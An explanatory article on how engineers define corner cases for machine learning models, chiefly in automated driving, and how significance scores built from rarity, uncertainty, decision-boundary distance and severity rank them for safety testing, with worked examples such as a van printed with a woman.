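# Measuring how much a corner case matters to the safety of a machine learning model

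## What corner cases are and why they need ranking

A corner case is an input or situation, usually rare, on which a machine learning model is likely to fail in a way that matters to its task. Engineers who build automated cars, medical image readers and other safety-critical systems look for such cases because a model that works well on ordinary inputs can still cause harm on an unusual one. They find more cases than they can test. A significance score is a number used to rank corner cases by how much they matter to safety, so that a team can test the most important ones first. Most of the research on these scores concerns automated driving.

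A car's pedestrian detector might mistake a life-sized photograph of a woman on the side of a delivery van for a person in the road, causing the car to brake. In a similar case, CarScoops reported that a Li Auto L9, a Chinese SUV with lidar, radar and cameras, mistook two vans on an expressway billboard for real vehicles, and the vehicle behind hit the SUV. According to DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, a driverless car made an emergency stop for the film characters on the side of a bus, and nobody was hurt.

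A team that tests a hundred vans with a woman printed on them, at every distance and in every light, has less time to test cases where children step out between parked cars. How much testing the van deserves depends on how the model classifies the photograph, how often such vans come by, what the car does next and who is driving behind it.

### How a model comes to be wrong

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable values, which engineers set by training it on examples. For the pedestrian detector, the training set is images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The model outputs predicted probabilities, for instance 0.93 for "person" and 0.07 for "not a person". The loss is a single number that measures the gap between this output and the correct label. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when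 p is 0.9, and 2.66 when p is 0.07. Training lowers the average loss over the training set. Engineers then measure the model's performance on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training, to estimate how well it will do on new inputs.

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. With two classes, this is usually where both probabilities are 0.5. If the detector gives the printed woman a 0.93 probability of being a person, her image lies on the wrong side of the boundary, and the output contains no sign of the mistake.

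Safety engineers add two concepts that the loss does not include. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as dry roads in one city by day. A hazard analysis lists what could cause harm and rates each hazard. For the van, an entry might be "hard braking for no reason with a vehicle close behind". An ordinary loss is the same for a phantom pedestrian in an empty car park as for one on a motorway.

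### Five meanings of one term

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a corner case, and their definitions cover different cases. One definition comes from software and hardware testing, where a corner case occurs when several parameters take unusual values at once. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), an industry vocabulary from the British standards body BSI, follows this usage and defines a corner case as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" in a driving scenario. It defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value. Thick fog would be an edge case, and thick fog with a cyclist riding against the traffic would be a corner case.

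That wording doesn't depend on how well the car handles the case, though an earlier one did. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) lists a version from January 2020 in which the system can handle each value alone but the combination challenges its capabilities. BSI removed the part about challenging the system's capabilities in June of that year. It withdrew the 2023 edition of its vocabulary in March 2025, and the current version is 6.0.

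Many machine learning researchers instead define corner cases by the model's behaviour. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, found both usages in the literature and defined a corner case as an input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour. It also noted that a corner case arguably need not be rare. If a detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, that corner case occurs every winter evening.

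*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) ties the term to the driving task by requiring a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Its detector locates relevant objects in a video frame, predicts the frame from the ones before it, and compares the prediction with the actual frame. A pedestrian who appears in a lane predicted to be empty gets a high score, but an unexpected bird in the sky does not.

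Other definitions rest on novelty. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) defines corner cases as unexpected and unknown situations, which perception methods often miss because nothing like them occurred in training. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) call a new sample a corner case when its probability under the training data distribution is close to zero. They distrust handmade lists of examples because such lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the data cover. They point to an earlier scheme that treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that drive the car under set conditions work only in traffic jams.

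The remaining definition is based on how useful a case is to engineers. In active learning, a method for choosing which examples people should label next, the best sample is the one whose label would improve the model most. *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) similarly measures the value of a corner case by how much it helps engineers evaluate and improve the vehicle. By this definition, a typical member of a large cluster of failures can be as valuable as a very rare event.

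Now suppose that the printed van is driving ahead of the car in clear daylight, that the detector reports a person, and that the training set contains no vehicles with people printed on them. The five definitions give these verdicts:

| What makes something a corner case | Is the printed woman one? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A rare combination of parameter values | No, the livery is one rare value, so she is an edge case | Low sun behind the van |
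| Wrong behaviour by the model | Yes | A new version of the detector that gets her right |
| An unpredictable relevant object in a relevant place | Doubtful, since the van is relevant but moves as expected | The van pulling out of a hidden driveway |
| Novelty relative to the training data | Yes | Adding such vans to the training set |
| Usefulness for improving the model | Unknown until someone retrains it | Evidence that such images reduce other errors too |

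Some of these differences matter in practice. Under the novelty definition, printed vans stop being a corner case once a team adds them to its training set, even though the model may still fail on them. The combination definition has the opposite fault, because it still counts a foggy junction as a corner case after the car has learned to handle it perfectly. Defining corner cases by wrong behaviour seems a better starting point for planning tests, provided that the error matters to the task. However, confirming an error requires running the model and knowing the right answer, and the ranking is needed before the tests exist.

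The term "edge case" adds to the confusion. In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no unified definition of it, and they covered edge cases and corner cases together because researchers often use the terms interchangeably. One proposal they discuss resembles BSI's distinction, except that a corner case can arise from a combination of normal values. A European workshop (ARCADE, 2021) noted that a German-American specification and a United Nations working group defined edge cases differently, and asked for more work on terminology.

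Rahmani and colleagues also quote a definition of an edge case as a situation that is rare for one driver but frequent enough across a full fleet to be a problem. This definition concerns exposure, which is how often the deployed system meets a case in the world. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing exposure from the kind of rarity that matters to a model, which is how thinly the training data cover the region in which a case lies. In the week a rental company puts a thousand electric scooters on the streets, for example, a car's exposure to scooters is high, but its training data may contain none.

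### Why an average hides the failures

Individual failures are worth looking for even when a model has a good average score on a test set, as Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues (2023) show in *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases*. They trained a neural network to outline the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle in magnetic resonance scans. Researchers usually grade such outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their two areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

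| Part of the heart | Mean Dice, all validation scans | Dice, Patient057 |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle | 0.912 | 0.352 |
| Right ventricle | 0.833 | 0.201 |
| Heart muscle | 0.848 | 0.441 |

Although the means look respectable, the network produced an anatomically impossible heart for one patient. In four of the eight image slices, it labelled the left ventricle as muscle and the muscle as right ventricle. This failure barely changes the mean because, in a set of 40 scans, a single left-ventricle score of 0.352 lowers a mean of about 0.93 by less than 0.015.

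Rajamani and colleagues found the patient by treating each scan's three Dice scores as a point and running an outlier detector on the points. The same patient stood out when they repeated the analysis with two other measures of segmentation quality, so the problem was the averaging, not the Dice score. A cardiac imaging specialist found unusually prominent papillary muscles in the scans, a feature the dataset underrepresents. Rajamani and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but want it confirmed on larger databases.

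They also found that the patient's scores fluctuated widely during training, while the averages rose smoothly. The left-ventricle score changed by 72 percentage points between two consecutive saved versions of the network. Choosing a different saved version raised that score from 0.352 to 0.798 and slightly improved the averages. The patient's improvement should be treated with some caution because they chose the new version by looking at that same patient's results, but the finding about averages does not depend on it.

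The outlier method can find and rank failures only among scans that experts have already labelled, because it needs the correct outline for each one. It also measures error rather than harm. A bad outline that a cardiologist rejects at a glance does less damage than a subtler one that changes a treatment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that general performance metrics are not usually sufficient for evaluating safety, and calls for metrics specific to particular scenarios and tasks.

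### What a ranking is for

Teams need to rank corner cases because they cannot test everything. Houben and colleagues observe that the space in which corner cases may lie quickly becomes too large to comprehend, since it depends on the hardware, the model's design and its training data. Rahmani and colleagues say that physically testing every possible situation is impractical.

Corner cases keep appearing after deployment too. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the robotaxis of the American company Waymo, by then in 15 US cities, as continually meeting situations they have no script for. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Road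 works and traffic police are common enough that anyone could have listed them as difficult situations. It is harder to decide how high they should rank.

A significance score may answer any of three questions here, and much of the disagreement between scores comes from mixing them up.

A single run of the detector shows whether it fails on the printed image of a woman. For the thousands of cases that nobody has run, a score can only estimate the chance of failure from signs such as the model's uncertainty.

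The type of object in a corner case is a poor guide to how much harm could follow. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a car's movements, bases risk on where the hazard is, whether it conflicts with the car's path and which responses are feasible. A stationary vehicle that blocks the lane may force the car to stop, while the same vehicle with enough free space beside it only requires the car to pass carefully. Similarly, the printed woman causes a jolt on a quiet street and perhaps a collision on an expressway. Risk also depends on frequency, since the National Academies define it as the product of harm and probability. A severe outcome that almost never happens can therefore rank below a moderate one that happens daily.

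The value of a test depends partly on how much the team would learn from it. After the detector has failed on twenty printed images of vans, testing a twenty-first teaches the team very little, even though the model is almost certain to fail and the harm would be just as great. The team would do better to spend the time on a repair, or on testing an image of a cyclist printed on the side of a tram, where the result is in doubt. A child half hidden by a parked car may be worth testing even if the detector will probably detect her, because the team needs strong evidence before relying on it to do so.

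Which corner cases matter most depends on what they are used for. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a survey, lists testing, training, dataset building, safety assessment and debugging among their uses. An engineer looking for bugs wants cases where the model is likely to fail, whatever the consequences. A safety assessor cares about harm and exposure, and someone extending a dataset wants examples the model can learn from.

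Researchers have proposed four main measures for building a significance score. Rarity is how thinly the training data cover the region where a case lies. Predictive uncertainty is how unsure the model is of its output. Distance to the decision boundary is how much an input would have to change before the model predicted a different class. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the model failed, and engineers take it from the hazard analysis, not from the model or its data.

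## How significance is defined in theory

The four measures would be easier to compare if researchers agreed on what quantity they should all estimate. Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024), in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, propose the expected loss on a case multiplied by how much the case matters to the task. Schmidt and colleagues reject such weights and define a corner case by the training data alone. Neither proposal accounts for how often a car encounters the case, which safety engineers include when they calculate risk.

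### Expected loss, weighted by relevance

Heidecker and colleagues start from the standard theory of learning from labelled examples, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) present it in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If a model h takes an input x and outputs h(x), its loss is ℓ(h(x), y) when the right answer is y. The expected loss of the model, which statisticians call its risk, is the average over all inputs and answers, each counted in proportion to how often it occurs:

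R(h) = ∫∫ ℓ(h(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy

Engineers cannot compute the expected loss exactly because the true distribution p(x, y) is unknown, so they use the average loss over a dataset instead. An average over all inputs cannot rank individual cases, so Heidecker and colleagues use the loss at a single input.

Suppose a camera image shows a dim upright shape at dusk, and that in 30 of every 100 such images the shape is a pedestrian. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a right answer cost 0. Predicting "pedestrian" then has an expected loss of 0.7, and predicting "no pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.3. The best prediction is "no pedestrian", and no detector that sees only these images can average less than 0.3 on them. The pointwise Bayes predictor, f*, is the ideal rule that makes the best prediction at every input separately:

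f*(x) = the answer ŷ with the smallest Σ ℓ(y, ŷ) p(y | x), summed over the possible right answers y

As with the phantom pedestrian, this loss ignores the consequences of an error. Heidecker and colleagues correct for that with a relevance weight w(x, y, c), a positive number that makes an error count for more where it matters more. The letter c stands for the context of the task, which covers whatever else affects importance, such as the distance to the object, the weather and the operational design domain. A case is a corner case if its expected relevance-weighted loss is above a threshold τ, even for the best prediction:

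min over ŷ of Σ w(x, y, c) ℓ(y, ŷ) p(y | x) > τ

(Their printed equation has "arg min" where this one has "min". Read literally, it would compare a prediction such as "pedestrian" with a number, but their wording shows that they mean the loss.) The team chooses τ. If the team only wants a ranking, it can ignore τ, and only the ratios between weights affect the order.

If the weight depends only on the input and the context, it multiplies the loss. For example, a weight of 10 for shapes within five metres raises a loss of 0.3 to 3. If the weight depends on the right answer, it can also change which prediction is best. Suppose missing a pedestrian counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Predicting "no pedestrian" then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while predicting "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The best prediction is now "pedestrian", and the case scores 0.7.

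*Misaligned by Design* (2025) analyses the same effect in models that output probabilities. If one class has 99 times the weight of the other, the best output for the heavily weighted class is high unless its true probability is very low. With the −ln p loss, the best output for a class with a true probability of 10% is about 0.92. A team that trained its detector with such weights, read the outputs as real probabilities and then applied the weights again in scoring would count them twice.

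### The two-class example

Heidecker and colleagues illustrate their definition with an artificial set of red and blue points on a plane. They fit a Gaussian process classifier, which gives a probability for each class at every position, and map the minimum expected loss. The loss is high along the decision boundary, where the two classes are about equally probable, and in areas far from the centres of the classes.

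A threshold on this unweighted loss would flag the whole boundary region. They think many of the points there are not corner cases, while potentially important points further away have a low loss and are missed. They therefore multiply the loss by a map of weights. Suppose a point on the boundary has a loss of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and a point far from it has a loss of 0.05 and a weight of 20. The weighted losses are 0.5 and 1.0, so a threshold of 0.8 flags only the distant point.

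The example illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is not evidence that weighting finds the dangerous cases, because Heidecker and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They leave testing on a real task, such as object detection, to future work, though they cite *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, 2023) as initial work on task-specific weights.

### Which probabilities to use

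There is a problem with p(y | x). In the formula it is the true probability of each answer, but in the two-class example it comes from the classifier. For the woman printed on the van, whom the detector gives a 0.93 probability of being a person, the choice changes the score completely. These are the unweighted losses, using −ln p:

| How the team computes the loss | Loss for the printed woman |
|---|---|
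| Best possible prediction, using the true probabilities | About 0, if the image clearly shows a photograph on a van |
| Best prediction if the detector's probabilities were correct | 0.25 |
| The detector's actual output, compared with the correct label | 2.66 |

The loss that remains for the best possible prediction comes from noise in the data. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on estimating uncertainty, uses this loss to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the actual model's extra loss to measure epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce only the extra loss, so the formula from Heidecker and colleagues, read literally, selects cases that training cannot fix. Yet they describe corner cases as those where more examples should improve the model. The formula also misses the printed woman, although they give a person on a vehicle's advertising banner as an example of a corner case.

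Their advice on using the definition is more sensible than the literal formula. They look for relevant cases where the weighted loss can still be reduced for training, and relevant cases where the model has a high loss for testing. After deployment, when the inputs are unlabelled, they compute the score from estimated probabilities.

Teams deciding which unlabelled cases to test are in the same position as teams after deployment. If they use the detector's own probabilities, a confident mistake gets a low score. Even a weight of 10 raises the printed woman's score only from 0.25 to 2.5, which is still less than her actual unweighted loss. The score is only as reliable as the model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

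Giving the model another feature may remove loss that training cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the model has one feature and separate completely when it has two. For the shape at dusk, the second feature might be a lidar reading that distinguishes a person from a post. A high score may therefore be a reason to add a sensor rather than collect more images.

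### Density in place of weights

Schmidt and colleagues object that relevance weights are ambiguous and that the score depends on the specific model. For example, one team might weight pedestrians by their distance from the car, and another by the time the car needs to reach them. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead on a motorway could get a low weight from the first team and a high one from the second.

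Their own definition, near-zero probability under the training data, has no weights. In symbols, P(x, y) ≈ 0 for an input x with label y. They distinguish two kinds:

- In a semantic corner case, part of the image shows something new, but the scene as a whole looks familiar. The label of the new object has almost no probability in the training data.
- In a covariate corner case, the whole image looks unlike the training data, but the labels are familiar.

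Their illustration uses a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with no bad weather and no aeroplanes. An aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, fog would be a covariate one, and an aeroplane in fog would be both.

The printed woman is harder to classify. Schmidt and colleagues write that a new object may be an unknown variant of a known category, which describes a van with an unusual livery. But their formula for semantic cases requires a label that the training data hardly covered, and "van" is a common label. She isn't a covariate case either, since the rest of the street looks normal.

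Any exact arrangement of pixels is extremely improbable, even in a photograph of an ordinary street, so a team has to estimate density over broader features and choose a cut-off for "near zero". To find covariate cases, Schmidt and colleagues estimate density from the internal features of a trained network, so their scores depend on a model too, although the definition doesn't.

The main objection to them is that density does not measure harm, as their own comparison with older categories of corner case shows. A new scenario can count as a corner case even if it makes a collision no more likely. A risky scenario that the training data already cover does not meet the density condition, and they treat it as a reason to adapt the car's behaviour, for instance by driving slowly near parked cars because children may appear. They also suggest that light fog may be a "less critical" corner case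 because it hardly affects the model's performance. They could not have made that judgement from density alone, because it depends on consequences.

Leaving out weights is also a choice about relevance, because it treats a novel cloud and a novel obstacle in the lane as equally important. This may do little harm when a team is deciding what data to collect, but for deciding what to test for safety, it seems better to use weights, write them down and check how much the ranking changes under other reasonable choices. The dependence on a specific model matters less in safety testing, because the team wants to know where that model fails.

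### Why a case can lose its status

Under both definitions, significance is temporary. Under the density definition, a case stops being significant once the model has been trained on it, as with the printed vans. For Heidecker and colleagues, a case becomes an ordinary sample when it is no longer relevant and uncertain, or when more examples like it are no longer expected to help.

The two definitions can disagree about when this happens. Suppose a team adds fifty images of cyclists at night to its training set. The density around such images rises immediately, but the weighted loss falls only if the retrained detector handles them better. (With the true probabilities in the formula, retraining would change nothing at all, since neither p(y | x) nor the best prediction depends on the training set. This is another reason to use the actual model's loss.)

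A case can also become significant again. If the operator raises the car's top speed from 30 to 60 km/h, missing a cyclist should get a higher weight, even if the detector and images stay the same. Retraining can also bring back an old error, much as the heart patient's score depended on which saved version of the network was used. A team should therefore record the model version and operating conditions for each score, and keep testing old corner cases after they are no longer priorities.

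### From one case to total risk

Weighted loss covers a single encounter, but risk also depends on how often such encounters happen. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define risk much as the National Academies do. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situations.

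Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to calculate the total. Engineers estimate the exposure to each scenario from driving data, and use simulation to estimate the probability of a crash and its consequences. They multiply the three numbers and add up the results over all scenarios in the operational design domain. Applied to the failures of a model, this becomes:

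total risk = Σ exposure × failure probability × severity

Severity here has to mean the average harm that follows a failure, since many failures cause no crash. For example, a car may miss a pedestrian in one video frame and detect her in the next.

Two other papers use parts of this sum, without a separate term for severity. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, multiplies the failure probability in each cell by the chance that the next input falls there, and adds the results to get the overall probability of a misclassification. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) ranks scenarios by combining how often they occur with how likely the vehicle is to fail in them. The paper argues that most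 earlier methods overvalued worst cases.

To see how much the choice of quantity matters, take two cases. Case A is a distant pedestrian whom the detector often misses, usually without consequence because it has time to find her later. Case B is a pedestrian close to the car in an odd posture. The detector rarely misses her, but a miss is ten times as serious. If a miss costs 1 and a detection costs 0, the expected loss equals the failure probability, and the relevance weight can stand in for severity:

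| | Case A: distant pedestrian | Case B: near pedestrian, odd posture | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.45 | 0.10 | A |
| Relevance weight | 1 | 10 | |
| Weighted loss per encounter | 0.45 | 1.0 | B |
| Encounters in the same period | 100 | 1 | |
| Total risk | 45 | 1 | A |

The arithmetic is correct in all of these rankings. An engineer who wants to find frequent errors or reduce the total harm would start with A, and one who wants to find the most dangerous single encounter would start with B.

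The last result depends heavily on the weight. B would match A on total risk if B's weight were 450 instead of 10. A weight of 450 may not be absurd if missing the distant pedestrian almost never matters and missing the near one is often fatal.

Total risk also depends on how the team groups its cases. Suppose it splits A into 100 narrower cases by distance, clothing and light, each with one encounter. Each now has a total risk of 0.45 and ranks below B, although nothing on the road has changed. Weighted loss per encounter doesn't have this problem if the new cases resemble each other. Zhao and colleagues fix the grouping by using cells of equal size, small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. But they report that the method is hard to scale up, and a camera image has far too many dimensions for a simple grid.

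Multiplying the average failure probability by the average severity can also give the wrong risk. Suppose that 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, where the detector fails with probability 0.2 and a failure has severity 10. In clear weather, the failure probability is 0.01 and the severity is 1. The correct risk per encounter is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.209. The average failure probability is 0.029 and the average severity is 1.9, so their product is only 0.055. The product is too low because failures are both more likely and more severe in fog.

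Putze and colleagues criticise a worked example in ISO 21448 for a similar fault. The example multiplies a rate of hazardous behaviour by three probabilities, but doesn't make each one conditional on everything that came before it. It also doesn't add up the different routes to the same harm. In their own example, sheets of ice slide off a truck's roof and hit an automated car. The car may be hit because it could not detect the ice and followed too closely, or because it detected the ice falling and swerved badly. They add up the probabilities of all such routes, which gives an upper limit on the risk because an accident that involves two routes is counted twice.

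Exposure is the hardest of the three factors to determine. Counting training examples does not measure it, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, engineers usually balance their training data so that the model does well on every category. Exposure also depends on the system. Putze and colleagues note that a car designed only for traffic jams, or one that tends to take motorways, will have a truck in front of it more often.

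Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that nobody can fully know how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. A simple approximation treats all inputs as equally likely. If a team makes this assumption with one example each of A and B, their total risks are 0.45 and 1.0, and B ranks first. To rank A first, the team would need to know that A is more than about 2.2 times as common as B.

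## How rare a case is in the training data

Rarity in the training data is a natural first measure because a team can study its own data before it runs any tests, although deciding what to count is hard. The team also has good reason to expect failures where examples are few. Training lowers the average loss, and 20 examples among 200,000 contribute almost nothing to that average, so the model can reach a low loss while still getting them wrong.

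### Counting labels and scene elements

The simplest method is to count labels. Suppose a dataset has 200,000 images, of which 100,000 contain a car and 20 contain geese. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, turn counts like these into a score with a formula from document search. They wanted a set of unusual driving scenes to test whether vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, forget general knowledge when engineers train them further on driving data. A language model first extracts scene elements, such as "police officer" or "ship", from written descriptions of the images. Each element e then gets a rarity

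r(e) = log((N + α) / (n + α))

where N is the number of images, n is the number that contain e, and α is a positive constant that keeps the score finite when n is zero. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, a car scores 0.69, geese score 9.2, and an element that appears in no image scores 12.2.

An image's score starts as the sum over its elements. On that basis a busy street with 30 elements as common as cars would score 20.8 and beat an empty road with geese on it. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the sum by

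(k + 1) / (k(1 − b + b × objects in the image / average number of objects) + 1)

where k and b set the strength of the correction. If the average is ten objects, k is 1.5 and b is 0.75, the busy street drops to 10.9 and the road with geese, counted as one object, rises to 15.4. They took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500, and reviewers then cut these to the 1,000 most challenging and uncommon. The formula narrowed the search, and people made the final choice.

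Measuring rarity by counting depends on which categories someone chose to count. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, Waymo sorted its driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris, and used rules and language models to pick scenes. Most such lists would have no category for the woman printed on the van. Her image has the common label "van", so it gets a low rarity unless someone has listed printed people separately.

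### Density in a feature space

Density estimates measure how rare an image is without needing a list. A neural network converts an image into a long vector of numbers, its features, before it makes a prediction. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar features, so a new image is rare if few training images lie near it in this feature space.

Schmidt and colleagues estimate density in two ways. The k-nearest-neighbour method stores the feature vector of every training image and measures how far the new image's vector z is from its 50th nearest neighbour, z₅₀:

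score = −‖z − z₅₀‖²

A score far below zero means the image is rare. Using the 50th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest keeps one odd training image from making the area around it look well covered.

The other method fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training vectors as K overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

p(z) = Σ πₖ N(z | μₖ, Σₖ), summed over the K clouds

Here μₖ is the centre of cloud k, Σₖ is its spread in each direction, and πₖ is its share of the data. Rarity is then −log p(z).

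To test these scores, they used U3HS, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and trained it on Cityscapes, which has no bad weather. They then measured how well each score separated ordinary Cityscapes images from five other kinds of images. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher rarity score than a random ordinary one. On a scale of 0 to 100, perfect separation gives 100 and guessing gives 50.

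For comparison, they also averaged the predictive uncertainty over all the pixels in an image, for U3HS and for a second network, Prior2Former (P2F).

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | 50th neighbour | Averaged uncertainty, U3HS | Averaged uncertainty, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| A2D2, from Audi | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
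| Cityscapes with added rain | 99.1 | 98.9 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 84.5 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

Density did far better than averaged uncertainty. An AUROC of 9.5 means that in about nine pairs out of ten, U3HS's averaged uncertainty was lower for the Indian street than for the familiar one. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because P2F's averaged uncertainty was higher than usual on the Indian streets and lower than usual on A2D2. Schmidt and colleagues blame the averaging, which discards the location of the uncertainty within the image. They add that both networks' uncertainty outputs suit small unknown objects better than a change across the whole scene.

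Schmidt and colleagues suspect that camera differences explain why rain scored slightly lower than the other three, which suggests that the near-perfect separation elsewhere is partly due to the camera rather than the street or the weather.

The result on fog was weaker. The study split the foggy images by fog density and measured how accurately both networks labelled them, using mean intersection over union. This measure divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, and averages this over the classes.

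| Fog | AUROC of the density score | Foggy images that pass as ordinary | Accuracy, P2F | Accuracy, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (0.005) | 67.8 | 84% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| Medium (0.01) | 87.2 | 45% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| Dense (0.02) | 98.5 | 7% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The third column uses a threshold that correctly accepts 95% of ordinary images. Light fog is hard to detect and reduces accuracy only slightly, while dense fog is easy to detect and reduces it by about seven points more. The three AUROCs average 84.5, the same as the overall result for fog, so the low overall figure comes mainly from fog that barely reduces the networks' accuracy.

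This is encouraging, but the correlation rests on three fog levels and compares whole groups of images. To rank corner cases, a team needs to know whether the rarest images within a group are the ones the network gets wrong, and the fog series doesn't test that.

Schmidt and colleagues ran a similar check on sensor faults, using 50 levels of random noise and white boxes of 20 sizes. Detection improved almost perfectly in step with the severity of the fault. They left out the smallest boxes because the score did not detect them reliably. The method averages features over the whole image, which would explain this, and it may also miss the printed woman because she fills only a small part of her image. For new objects, they relied instead on uncertainty at each pixel and showed only a few examples, including a frisbee and a bear.

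In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that low density goes with errors. They use features from large networks trained on much more varied images, because they think networks trained on small datasets learn features too poor for this purpose. When they removed the images that looked least like Cityscapes, segmentation networks did notably better on the rest.

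### Likelihood-based surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, developed a related measure for software testing. They record the activation of each neuron in a chosen layer of the network, which gives a vector a(x) for every input x. Kernel density estimation then places a small bell-shaped bump K on the vector of each of the n training inputs and averages the height of the bumps at the new one:

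f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)), summed over the training inputs xᵢ

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is −log f(x). If the density falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, LSA rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compare an input only with training inputs that the model puts in the same class. An image may be ordinary for a street scene but a very odd example of a pedestrian. This comparison could flag the printed woman as unusual, but only if the model's activations for her differ from those for real pedestrians. They may well be similar, since the detector gives her a 0.93 probability of being a person. A density score that uses the features of the model under test can therefore repeat that model's mistakes.

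Kim and colleagues tested LSA on two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the objects of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower on inputs with higher LSA, but the choice of layer made a large difference. They also used LSA to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model fail. For one type of attack on the digits, the AUROC was 99.5 with an early layer and 38.0 with the last hidden layer, where the altered images looked less surprising than normal ones.

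Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit network 100 times from different random starts. LSA's mean AUROC was 92 for adversarial images and 78 for realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast. The adversarial result varied from 88 to 96 across the networks, so Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA over several trained models. The width of the bumps also affected the results. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, chose a version of surprise adequacy based on distances between activations because LSA takes more computation and tuning.

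The inputs with the highest LSA aren't always the best tests. Kim and colleagues point out that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier, so they recommend inputs that are surprising up to a limit.

### Rare objects within a common class

A label such as "vehicle" covers both a hatchback and a flatbed trailer with a crane. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a Waymo study, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) looked for rare objects within such classes. They computed features for each detected object instead of the whole scene, so that a small object's features were not averaged with those of everything around it. They estimated the density of these features with a normalising flow, a network that reversibly converts them into a simple bell-shaped distribution whose density is easy to calculate.

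The main idea was to separate rare objects from merely difficult ones. A distant car behind a hedge is difficult to detect because the lidar returns few points from it, and more training examples would not help much. An oversized trailer in plain view is difficult only because the detector was trained on few examples like it. The detector's uncertainty about the car is called aleatoric, and its uncertainty about the trailer is called epistemic.

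They built a second score on this idea. Five detectors, trained from different random starts, disagree about both kinds of object. Jiang and colleagues therefore took the objects with the most disagreement and discarded any that were 50 metres away or more, or had 200 lidar points or fewer. To see whether the scores found rare objects, they counted vehicles longer than seven metres among the selected ones:

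| How they selected objects | Share longer than 7 metres |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without difficult objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without difficult objects | 31.9% |

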